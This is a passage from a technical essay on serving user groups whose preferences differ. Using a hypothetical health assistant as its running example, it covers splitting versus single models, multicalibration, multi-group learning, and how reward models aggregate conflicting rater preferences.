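By this count, splitting lowers the worst-served group's disappointment rate from 70% to 30%. A generic model that chose between the answers at random could lower it to 50%. The table also shows that if the company had to give everyone the same answer, judging by the worst-served group would favor the full one, even though it disappoints nearly two-thirds of users.

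Judging by the average has the opposite fault. Clinicians gave only 10% of the ratings, so the single prediction with the lowest average loss is 0.3, which is perfect for lay users and off by 0.6 for clinicians. The average loss is only 0.06, so splitting could reduce it by no more than that. Wang and colleagues prove that the average gain from splitting cannot exceed the minority's share of the population times its average disagreement with the majority. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would see little reason to split, even if it served its clinicians badly.

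### Estimating the benefit from real data

The company can estimate both drivers before it trains any adapters. It needs three fairly small predictors and a sample of users whose profession it knows. The first predicts from a request whether a clinician wrote it. If it does little better than chance, the groups send similar requests. If it is nearly always right, a generic model could also infer the user's group from the request. The second predicts which answer clinicians will prefer, and the third does the same for lay users. Running both on the same requests shows how much the groups disagree.

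Wang and colleagues use the same three ingredients to compute the benefit of separate models when the loss is the higher of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, a sensible measure in medicine. They tested the method on artificial data with 10,000 examples per group, where they knew the true benefit. Its estimates were closer to the truth than those obtained by training generic and separate classifiers of three standard types and comparing them. The estimates depend on the three predictors, whose probabilities have to match real frequencies.

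They also compared generic and separate classifiers on 40 OpenML datasets with at least 8,000 examples per group, again using an arbitrary feature as the group. Where the groups' best classifiers were similar, splitting helped little. In two datasets, the best classifiers differed but the inputs were similar enough for the theory to guarantee a gain, and splitting helped a lot. Where both the classifiers and the inputs differed, logistic regression, a simple method, always gained noticeably from splitting, while decision trees, which are more flexible, sometimes gained little.

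### How much data a group needs

All of this assumes that each group has enough data to find its own best model. A small group may do better by learning partly from outsiders, even if they want somewhat different things. Dwork and colleagues derive a threshold above which a group should ignore outsiders' data altogether:

n ≥ (2/D²) ln(2|C|/δ)

Here n is the number of examples from the group, |C| is the number of candidate models, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. D limits how much the margin between two candidates can differ from one group to another. If one candidate beats another by 5 percentage points among clinicians and D is 0.1, the same candidate can lose by at most 5 points among lay users. When D is 0, the margins are the same in every group, and an outsider's rating is as useful as a member's.

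With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.5. The threshold is then about 3,500 examples if D is 0.1 and 14,000 if D is 0.05, so halving the disagreement quadruples the data a group needs before it should have its own model.

| Group | Ratings | Margin of error from own ratings | Passes at D = 0.1? | Passes at D = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay English speakers | 70,000 | 0.022 | Yes | Yes |
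| Lay speakers of other languages | 20,000 | 0.042 | Yes | Yes |
| English-speaking clinicians | 7,000 | 0.071 | Yes | No |
| Other clinicians | 3,000 | 0.108 | No | No |

The rule follows from the third column, which gives the largest gap, with 95% confidence, between the model a group would pick using only its own ratings and the best candidate for that group. A group passes when this gap is no larger than D, the most that outsiders' data could mislead it. Below the threshold, the best weight for outsiders' ratings lies between ignoring them and counting them in full. The company can find it as Dwork and colleagues did, by trying several weights and testing each on held-out ratings.

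The answer depends heavily on D, so the company should estimate it from its data. On dosage detail alone, lay users prefer the short answer by 40 percentage points and clinicians prefer the full one by 80, so D is 1.2. But an adapter learns from ratings of every kind. If one comparison in twenty concerned dosage and the groups agreed on everything else, D would be only 0.06 and the threshold about 9,700 ratings. Neither group of clinicians has that many alone, but together they have 10,000. Clinicians in both groups prefer full detail equally often, so merging them would not make this behavior worse for either group.

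A group can also pass the test but gain nothing from having its own model. Lay speakers of other languages have plenty of ratings at either value of D, but they want the same level of detail as lay English speakers, so splitting the two groups has no benefit for that behavior.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, study participants who each hold their own data. They prove that training one shared model gives the best possible worst-case guarantee if the data differ by less than a certain amount, and that training a separate model for each participant does if the data differ by more. Choosing between these two options is therefore enough in the worst case, although a mix of the two may still do better on a particular dataset. The proof requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which language model training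 doesn't have.

Data runs short quickly as groups get smaller. If the company also divided its users into five equal age bands, it would have 20 groups, and the smallest would have about 600 ratings each. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) points out that separate models fail once groups overlap or become too numerous to list. Single predictors built for many groups avoid that problem.

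### From classifiers to language models

The generic model used to calculate the benefit of splitting doesn't have access to the user's group, but a language model can. *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) notes that separate classifiers are equivalent to one classifier that branches on the group. A linear classifier can branch this way only if someone adds inputs that multiply the group by every other input. A large language model doesn't need these extra inputs, and if its system prompt states the user's profession, it can behave much like a model tuned separately for that profession.

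A more flexible model can remove the need for splitting even when it isn't told which group an input comes from. Wang and colleagues give an example with a single numerical input. One group's inputs cluster around −5, and the right answer for that group is "yes" above −5. The other group's inputs cluster around 5, and the right answer is "yes" below 5. A model that can use only one cutoff gives one group wrong answers half the time, so the benefit of splitting is 1/2. A model that can use an interval says "yes" between −5 and 5 and is almost always right for both groups, so splitting would gain almost nothing. Modern networks make many such distinctions internally. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a survey, describes explicit splitting as the counterpart of what attention and mixture-of-experts layers do when they process different inputs differently within one network.

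But a single model that could behave like separate models may not do so. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) suggests one reason is that training tends to settle on the simpler pattern that works for the majority, even though a single ideal classifier could in principle serve both the majority and a minority.

Telling the model about the group does not reliably solve this. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared real people's ratings of how intimate, offensive or polite short texts were with ratings from 23 open models. The models rated the texts with and without a description of the person whose view they should take. Describing one or two attributes, such as race or age, brought the ratings of 10 of the 11 models without instruction training closer to those of the group described. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped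 five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

The losses fell mostly on minorities. When the instruction-tuned models were asked to rate comments as a Black person would, their ratings were further from Black people's than when they had no description of the rater. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found comments 0.05 more offensive than the average rater did, but the description raised the models' ratings by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet describing the rater as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.04. The models seem to have applied a stereotype. Larger models were no better at adjusting to a group, although the largest had 70 billion weights, probably far fewer than today's frontier models. "Clinician" is also an easier label to adjust to than race or gender, because it is clearly relevant to what the person needs.

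The numerical thresholds don't apply well to adapters. An adapter for one matrix in the earlier example has 131,072 weights. If each takes up 16 bits, there are 2 to the power of about 2.1 million possible adapters, and Dwork's formula would require roughly 290 million ratings from each group at D = 0.1. In practice, developers train useful adapters on thousands of examples, because training starts from a capable model and explores only a tiny fraction of the possible adapters. The company can still rely on the general pattern that groups which disagree less need more data before they should get separate models, but it will have to find the actual amount by training on samples of different sizes.

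A classifier's loss also covers only one label, whereas an adapter trained on ratings of dosage answers might change the assistant's tone or honesty too. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that models trained on women's feedback about toxicity were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on average, and that the training had no significant effect on their emotional awareness. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only one pair of traits, and the small difference suggests that splitting by gender would have gained little on toxicity anyway.

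In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared separate adapters with one model whose prompt named the group. They used a small model, Phi-3 Mini, and existing adapters trained on Reddit posts by members of particular groups, such as Germans or conservatives. Each version answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times. For eight of ten groups, the adapters came closer to the real distribution of answers than the prompted model did.

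The adapters did worse than the prompted model at reproducing how opinions go together across groups, for example whether groups that value family more also respect authority more. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the prompted model scored 0.16 and the adapters 0.09, while two random halves of the real survey data matched almost perfectly. When the researchers combined the questions into broad topics, the prompted model's score rose to 0.24 and the adapters' score fell to about zero. Williams and colleagues suggest that separately trained adapters may diverge from one another, while a prompted model produces every group's answers from the same weights.

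The adapters' better match for eight groups may have come from extra data rather than from separation, because they had learned from thousands of posts by members of each group and the prompted model had not. The health company can rule out the effect of extra data by training one model on all 100,000 ratings, with the user's profession stated in each, and comparing it with adapters trained on the same ratings. Any advantage the adapters still had would then come from separation.

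## Serving every group well with a single model

Clinicians would not need their own model if a shared one served them just as well. The health company could try giving everyone the same language model, which drafts both a short and a full answer, and the same small predictor, which estimates how likely the user is to prefer the full one. The theory below is about whether the predictor can be accurate for every group at once, including overlapping groups.

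### Calibration and multicalibration

A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance turn out to be "yes", and likewise for every other probability it gives. This is a weak requirement. Users prefer full dosage detail in 36% of the company's comparisons, so a predictor that outputs 0.36 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. But it is wrong about both groups, because clinicians prefer full detail 90% of the time and lay users 30%.

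Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter condition called multicalibration. The predictor must be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. If S_v stands for the members of group S who receive the score v, the condition is

|v − average true probability in S_v| ≤ α

for every group S and every score v, where α is the tolerance. The definition exempts a fraction α of each group, because some combinations of group and score contain too few people to check.

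The condition applies at each score, which matters because predictions can be right on average for a group without being right for its members. For example, if every nurse has a 50% chance of preferring the full answer, and a predictor gives half of them a probability of 1 and the other half 0, its average for nurses is exactly right even though each prediction is off by 50 percentage points.

How much multicalibration protects people depends on which groups are in the collection. If the company lists only clinicians and lay users, the predictor can still give pediatric nurses the average for all clinicians. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore favor rich collections, such as every group that a combination of four attributes can define. But the collection cannot include every conceivable group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*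 that the people a predictor gets wrong are themselves a group on which it fails, so only a perfect predictor would pass.

### Correcting one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that makes a predictor multicalibrated:

1. Start with any predictor, such as one that outputs 0.5 for everyone.
2. Find a group and a score level where the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance, skipping combinations that are too small to measure.
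3. Shift the predictions for those people by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no such group and score level remain.

Suppose the company starts with the predictor that outputs 0.36 for everyone. The largest gap is among clinicians, so the algorithm raises their predictions to 0.9. It then lowers the lay users' predictions to 0.3. Each correction reduces the mean squared error by the group's share of the ratings times the square of the gap.

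| Correction | Share of ratings | Gap | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, 0.36 to 0.9 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.02916 |
| Lay users, 0.36 to 0.3 | 90% | 0.06 | 0.00324 |
| Both | 100% | | 0.0324 |

Correcting the prediction for clinicians, who are a tenth of the users, accounts for nine-tenths of the improvement. With a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm would stop after that correction and leave the prediction for lay users at 0.36. Together, the two corrections reduce the squared error from 0.2304 to 0.198. Some error remains because people in the same profession want different things and the predictor's only input is their profession.

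The same formula shows why the algorithm must stop. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the algorithm skips any combination with less than 1% of the ratings. Each correction then reduces the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.000025. A predictor that starts at 0.5 for everyone has a squared distance of at most 0.25, so it needs at most 10,000 corrections. When groups overlap, a correction for clinicians may partly undo an earlier one for Portuguese speakers, but the squared distance still falls each time, so the algorithm can't loop forever.

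This argument assumes that the company knows the true frequencies, but in practice it has to estimate them from a sample. The algorithm chooses each check based on earlier results, so it can fit chance patterns in the sample. To prevent this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add a little random noise to the results, a technique from privacy research. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so doubling that number requires little more data. Computing time grows in direct proportion to the number of groups, and finding a badly served group in a very large collection can be prohibitively slow.

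### Accuracy, parity and biased data

In the previous section's example, putting a heavy weight on parity could reward the company for making its English version worse. Multicalibration never does this, because each correction moves predictions closer to the truth.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difference with Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that equalized its false-alarm rates across the two populations might have to understate the risk for Ashkenazi customers. A multicalibrated predictor has to estimate risk correctly for both populations. If the collection includes smaller groups within them, the predictor also cannot assign every Ashkenazi customer the average Ashkenazi risk.

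However, the method does not correct for flaws in the data. If Portuguese-speaking users rated answers from a badly translated version of the assistant, the predictor would accurately learn their opinion of those translations, which may differ from their opinion of good ones. The method also does little for groups that have few examples or that can't be identified from any recorded attribute.

### Multi-group learning

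Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, set a broader goal, multi-group learning, which works with other measures of loss. Given a class of models and a collection of groups, they look for one predictor f that satisfies

L_g(f) ≤ min_h L_g(h) + ε for every group g

Here L_g is the loss on group g, and the minimum is over all models h in the class. The single predictor must do nearly as well on each group as the model that group would get if the company tuned a separate model for each group. The predictor can be more complex than any model in the class, and often must be. For example, no single linear rule could serve both lay users and clinicians when technicality had opposite effects on them, but a predictor that combines two linear rules can.

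If the groups don't overlap, the company can give each group the model that works best for it. This becomes difficult when someone belongs to two groups whose best models differ.

Whether a suitable predictor exists depends on the loss. One always exists if the loss is an average of penalties for individual people, such as the error rate or squared error. One also exists for calibration error, although that isn't an average of this kind. But there may be none if the loss is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Rothblum and Yona explain why for losses that have a single best prediction for any one person considered alone. To guarantee a suitable predictor, that best prediction must depend only on the person's own features and probabilities, not on who else is in the population.

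The false-alarm and miss rates don't meet this condition. Suppose a 30-year-old heart patient sends a message that has a 30% chance of describing an emergency. Emergencies make up 10% of messages from people under 35 and 50% of messages from heart patients. To minimize the average of the two rates in a group, a predictor should flag every message whose chance of describing an emergency is higher than the group's emergency rate. It should therefore flag this message to serve people under 35 but leave it unflagged to serve heart patients. The company can avoid the conflict by assigning a fixed penalty to each missed emergency and each false alarm, which makes the loss an average over individuals again.

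Rothblum and Yona also warn that a company could manipulate the guarantee. It could delete the data that identifies a group, or offer only models that work badly for that group, and then truthfully report that its predictor is nearly as good as the best one available. An auditor would have to examine the choice of groups and models as well as the guarantee itself.

### Decision lists

*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) builds the single predictor as a decision list. Each line has the form "if the user is in this group, use this model; otherwise go to the next line". The algorithm, PREPEND, starts with the model that is best for the whole population. It then searches for a model that beats the current list on some group by more than a set margin, adds a line for that group and model at the top, and repeats until it finds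 no such model.

The health company's list would start with one line, "short answer for everyone". The full answer does far better among clinicians, so PREPEND puts "clinician: full answer" at the top. The share of disappointed users falls from 36% to 28%, the same drop as with separate models. No further line based on profession or language would help, so the list ends with two lines.

Each new line lowers the overall loss by at least the group's share times the margin, so PREPEND must eventually stop, for much the same reason as the correction algorithm. If that product is always at least 0.005, a list with a starting loss of 0.36 can gain at most 72 lines.

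The order of the lines matters because a new line overrides older ones for anyone in both groups. If an older group then does too badly, PREPEND adds another line for it. The company can't work out the order in advance from the size of each group and each model's loss on it, because these numbers don't show how the models perform where the groups overlap. Tosh and Hsu construct two populations in which these numbers are identical, yet any decision list falls at least 12.5 percentage points short for some group in one population or the other.

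An even simpler method is to train one model for each group and have the models for all of a person's groups vote. This works if every group has a model that makes no mistakes for that group. Otherwise it can fail. In one example with three groups, voting always leaves some group more than 25 points worse off than its best model would. This is a reason to be cautious about routers that blend the adapters of every group a person belongs to.

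Decision lists need a lot of data because their guaranteed shortfall shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving it takes eight times as many. Tosh and Hsu have another method that needs only four times as many. It treats each pair of group and model as an expert that makes predictions only for members of that group, and gives more weight to experts that have predicted well. The finished predictor picks at random among the weightings from every stage of training, so a patient who asks the same question twice could get two different predictions.

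### How much data a single predictor needs

In *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor settled in October 2026 how much data multi-group learning requires. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples is of the order of

(d_G + d_H) / ε²

Here d_G measures the richness of the collection of groups, and d_H measures the richness of the class of models. Each is a VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the collection or class can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. Under mild conditions, no method can succeed with fewer examples, however much computing it uses. The two measures add rather than multiply, so a rich collection of groups adds only about as much to the data needed as an equally rich class of models does.

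Separate models can't match this when groups overlap. Suppose the company records ten yes-or-no attributes of its users. If it trains a model for each of the 1,024 combinations, each model gets an average of about 98 of the company's 100,000 ratings. If it trains a model for each attribute instead, every user has ten models and no rule for choosing among them. There are 59,049 groups that can be defined by specifying some of the attributes and ignoring the rest, and every user belongs to 1,024 of them. The company could still list these groups, but it couldn't list all the groups that, say, small decision trees over many features could define.

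Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that training a model for each combination does poorly when there are many groups. With Tosh and Hsu's weighted experts, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is about 11 for 59,049 groups.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because Okoroafor's ε is the shortfall multiplied by the group's share of the population. Clinicians who write in other languages gave 3% of the ratings, so an ε of 0.01 allows the predictor to be 33 percentage points worse for them than their best model. Reducing that gap to 5 points would take about 44 times as much data.

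Okoroafor gives another algorithm for cases where the company can list the groups each user belongs to. For a small group, it needs only about as much data as training on that group alone would. But it may train a model up to 2k/ε times, where k is the largest number of groups that any user belongs to. With k = 1,024 and ε = 0.05, that is 40,960 training runs. A company could do this with a small predictor of preferences, but not with adapters for a large language model.

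Some groups need less data than these bounds suggest. A group's shortfall normally shrinks with the square root of its number of examples, so four times the data halves it. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues give a condition under which four times the data cuts it to a quarter. A group meets this condition if, for example, the class contains the best possible classifier for the group and no one in the group has close to a 50% chance of giving either answer. On dosage detail, the 90% and 30% preferences are both well away from 50%, so clinicians and lay users would probably meet it. The same predictor learns at the faster rate for groups that meet the condition and at the ordinary rate for the rest, and the company doesn't have to know which groups meet it.

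### The router inside the single model

A rule that gives clinicians a full answer and everyone else a short one is a single predictor by the theory's definition, but it is also a router that sends each user to one of two models. Multicalibrated predictors have a similar structure. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes storing every correction in a list and applying the list in order to each new case. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the correction algorithm makes a predictor more complex as it improves accuracy.

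So a company that chooses a single model still has rules that treat groups differently. It should ask whether anyone can read those rules, since the methods differ greatly in how readable they make them.

| Method | What the finished predictor contains | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| PREPEND | An ordered list of groups and models | Yes, if the list is short |
| Correction algorithm | A list of shifts by group and score | In principle, but it may have thousands of entries |
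| Weighted experts | One weighting of all the experts for each training example | Hardly |
| Okoroafor's general algorithm | As many predictors as there are training examples, each with as many pairs of group and model | No |
| MCGrad | Up to thousands of small decision trees | Only with special tools |

MCGrad is a correction method that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *MCGrad* that engineers often struggle to say which groups need protection, so the method requires only a list of features, such as age and country. It then trains decision trees to find regions where the predictions are off, corrects those predictions, and repeats. On one public dataset it ran for 35 rounds, or about 3,300 trees at the default of 94 per round.

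Finding groups automatically is useful when nobody knows where a model fails. But the health company has decided that caution may differ only where the groups' circumstances differ, and it can check a two-line list against that decision in a minute. If thousands of trees together reduced the number of warnings for older users in some countries, that effect would not appear in any single line. The company could withhold age and country from the correction step, although other features might act as proxies for them. It could also use the trees only to find problems, and then write the corrections it accepts as explicit rules.

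### When correction adds little

Hansen and colleagues ran correction algorithms more than 45,000 times to find out when they help. They used five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and measured the calibration error of the worst-served group. On tabular data, correction usually gave simple neural networks no statistically significant improvement. It also did little for random forests and logistic regression, which, like the neural networks, tend to be calibrated from the start. The main exception was a dataset of mortgage applications, where the error fell by 0.03 to 0.07.

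*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* offers a theoretical reason. A sufficiently large and well-trained network has already removed most of the errors detectable with a simple group rule, because removing them lowers its loss. Hansen and colleagues point out that the proof assumes an idealized form of training.

Correction helped more with text and images, in five of six cases. But isotonic regression, a much simpler method that rescales everyone's scores in the same way and keeps them in the same order, sometimes did as well or better. For a small language model that classified online comments as toxic or not, the original correction algorithm cut the worst group's error from 0.06 to 0.043, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.032. Correction did better on Amazon reviews, where it cut the error from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression cut it only to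 0.078.

Correction also uses up data that could have trained the model. On the mortgage data, calibration for the worst group was best when the researchers held back 40% of the training data for correction, but accuracy was best at 10%. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) likewise notes that on some tasks, ordinary calibration gives better multicalibration than splitting the data does. The largest model in these experiments had only 90 million weights, so the results are a better guide to small predictors than to language models.

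Meta's results are more favorable. In live tests, MCGrad beat Platt scaling, another method that rescales predictions the same way for everyone, on 24 of 27 models. On a second platform with 120 models, it improved log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, for 88.7% of them. The median improvement was only 1.4%, but a tenth of the models improved by 26.5% or more.

On 11 public datasets, MCGrad cut a measure of multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. However, this measure reflects how strong the statistical evidence of an error is, so a tiny error in three million records can produce a high value. Where the starting model was already nearly calibrated, MCGrad reduced the measure by 2.8%. Both studies therefore suggest that correction improves a few good predictors a lot but does little for most of them.

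The health company should train one predictor with profession and language as inputs, rescale its scores for everyone, and only then check each group. The check won't be very precise for small groups. The 3,000 ratings from clinicians who write in other languages, spread evenly over ten score levels, leave 300 per level. That gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the company shouldn't correct gaps smaller than that.

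### Predicting when a language model is right

The same method can estimate whether a language model's answer is correct, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) start with a rough confidence score for each answer and correct it within groups, without changing the language model. An assistant could use the corrected score to warn users about doubtful answers.

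Earlier work had grouped answers by topic. Fedorova and colleagues also group them by the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. In one set of answers about computer security, the topic-corrected predictor looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% when 74.7% of the answers were correct. But among answers where the model had considered several plausible options, only 50% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The predictor was overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second, and these errors canceled out in the average.

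They tested the method on Qwen3-8B, an open model, with four sets of questions. The table gives the mean squared error of the confidence scores, so lower is better.

| Questions | Original scores | One correction for all answers | Corrected by topic | Corrected by topic and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
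| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups lowered the error by 4.5% to 15% compared with topics alone. Still, the single correction for all answers accounts for most of the improvement on every set, which agrees with Hansen and colleagues' advice to try simple calibration first. On three of the four sets, reasoning groups alone also did better than topics alone, so the way the model reasoned was a better clue to its errors there than the question's topic.

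The groups in this experiment are kinds of answers, but the company could add groups of users. If answers that the assistant marks as 90% certain are right 90% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Portuguese, it is less honest about its uncertainty with Portuguese speakers. With a multicalibrated score, 90% would mean the same accuracy in every language, even where the answers differ in tone and detail. To build one, the company needs answers in each language that experts have marked as right or wrong. The questions must resemble real requests, because Fedorova and colleagues found that each predictor worked best on the kind of questions it had learned from.

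### Accurate predictions of bad preferences

All these guarantees are about predicting a label, and they are only as good a guide to behavior as the label is. Better predictions of whether an answer is correct are useful, but even a perfect prediction of which answer a user prefers can be a poor reason to give that answer. For example, if a group prefers vaccine answers that leave out the side effects, a multicalibrated predictor would reflect that preference, but the company should include the side effects anyway.

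Even where preferences can legitimately decide how the assistant responds, an accurate prediction of them still leaves the company with choices to make. If the probability that a lay user prefers the detailed answer is 0.3, the company must decide whether to give all lay users the short answer or to offer the details behind a link. It must also decide whose ratings should count when people disagree about how the assistant ought to behave toward everyone. A single score blends their judgments, however well calibrated it is. Pairwise calibration at least keeps the disagreement visible, because it uses several reward models to reproduce how people split over each pair of answers.

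## Learning from groups whose preferences conflict

The health company can predict which users want full dosage detail, but a language model learns its behavior from a reward model's scores, and those scores are based on the judgments of people who disagree. The company can train a separate model or adapter on each group's scores when behavior may differ between groups. But it has to resolve the disagreement into one set of scores for behavior that must be the same for everyone, such as the response to someone who may have taken an overdose.

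### What a single reward model learns

Most reward models use the formula given earlier, which turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them. It is known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Run backwards, it turns a share of votes, p, into a gap in scores:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Whose ratings | Prefer full detail | Full answer's score minus short answer's |
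|---|---|---|
| Lay users | 30% | −0.85 |
| Clinicians | 90% | +2.20 |
| Everyone together | 36% | −0.58 |

The formula assumes that a lopsided vote reflects a strong preference and an even vote a weak one. That is reasonable for one person who rates a little inconsistently. In a mixed population, though, an even vote could mean that nobody cares, or that each half strongly prefers a different answer.

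In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how pooling ratings from different groups affects a minority. They had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences, trained one reward model on all the ratings, and checked how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
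| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to make the reward model worse than a coin flip for the minority.

They also prove that a group must lose something when its model comes from pooled scores. The alignment gap is the reward that a group gives up by getting the shared model instead of one trained on its own scores. For a group with a share η of the ratings, it is at least

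c × ε × (1 − η)

With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. The constant c depends on the reward model's features and on how close training keeps the language model to its starting point. Cutting a group's share from a half to a tenth raises this minimum by a factor of only 1.8, so it depends more on how unusual the group's preferences are than on how small the group is. The proof assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

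### The Borda count

The scores can match the pooled vote exactly when there are only two answers, but with three or more, one set of scores usually can't match every vote, so training has to compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the compromise ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

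Suppose the company also shows its raters a dosing table with no explanations. Everyone prefers the full answer to the table, and the 36% who want full detail prefer even the table to the short answer.

| Answer | Against short | Against full | Against bare table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Full | 36% | | 100% | 68% |
| Bare table | 36% | 0% | | 18% |

If raters see each pair equally often, the full answer now gets the highest score, although 64% of them still prefer the short answer. The full answer wins because every rater prefers it to the bare table. If the company had left the bare table out, the short answer would have won.

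A rater who wants the short answer to win can exploit this by falsely rating the bare table above the full answer. If just over 8% of the raters did so, the full answer's average would drop below 64% and the short answer would come first again.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They stress that more data doesn't help, because the ranking depends on which answers the raters see and how often. To see how much this matters for real opinions, they estimated scores for the options in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Changing how often each option appeared altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. In half of these cases, shifting less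 than 23% of the appearances from one option to another was enough.

The Borda count can also favor an answer that nobody strongly prefers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average score, but the medium length wins about 50.3% of its comparisons against each, so training favors it.

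### What anonymous ratings cannot reveal

Comparisons from anonymous raters don't contain enough information to choose the answer with the highest average value to users. Suppose 5% of users have kidney disease, and a warning about the drug is worth 100 points to each of them and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. The warning's average value is 4.05 points, yet 95% of raters prefer the answer without it. If the warning were worth only 1 point to each kidney patient, its average value would be −0.9 points, but the ratings would be the same.

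Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from such data, however many ratings it has. In their example, a college-admissions assistant learns from its mostly well-off users not to mention a grant for low-income students. They also find that ordinary training does rank answers by average value when people's differences act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Disagreement about dosage detail doesn't meet that condition, because it depends on what the answer says.

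The missing information is who gave which rating. According to Shirali and colleagues, just knowing that two ratings came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction. With one rating from every type of user on every pair, a developer can learn the average exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all of them agree. Suppose one lay user and one clinician rate each dosage pair. Both choose the full answer 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9) and the short one 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1). The logarithm of 27/7 is 1.35, which is the sum of the two groups' scores, −0.85 and 2.20.

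This discards two-thirds of the ratings. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, no loss that trains the language model directly can use the discarded ratings and still guarantee finding the average. When they trained Llama-3-8B on simulated users who wanted long, short or medium answers, the method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical.

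The company has to choose which average to use, and more data can't settle that choice. If it counts the two groups equally, the full answer leads by 0.68 points and everyone gets it, but if it counts every user equally, the full answer trails by 0.54 points and nobody gets it.

A company can detect disagreement among raters even when it knows nothing about them. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or instructions, is affecting the ratings. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of rating preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's limits, compared with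 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings. Scoring answers by the bottom of their range lowered the figure for the mixed data to 13.4%, but also reduced accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

The health company knows which question it asked its raters, so it should keep the two kinds of rating separate from the start. If it mixes them, a popular answer could earn enough points for helpfulness to outweigh a breach of a hard limit.

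### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a single language model that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. If R_u(π) is the average reward that group u gets from model π, training looks for

max_π min_u R_u(π)

with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This is the max-min objective.

The method works without group labels, as long as it is given the number of groups and which ratings came from the same person. It starts with one reward model per group, then repeatedly assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retrains each one on its assigned raters. In a test with 60 simulated raters, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The language model then trains in steps, each improving the score of whichever group is worst off at that point.

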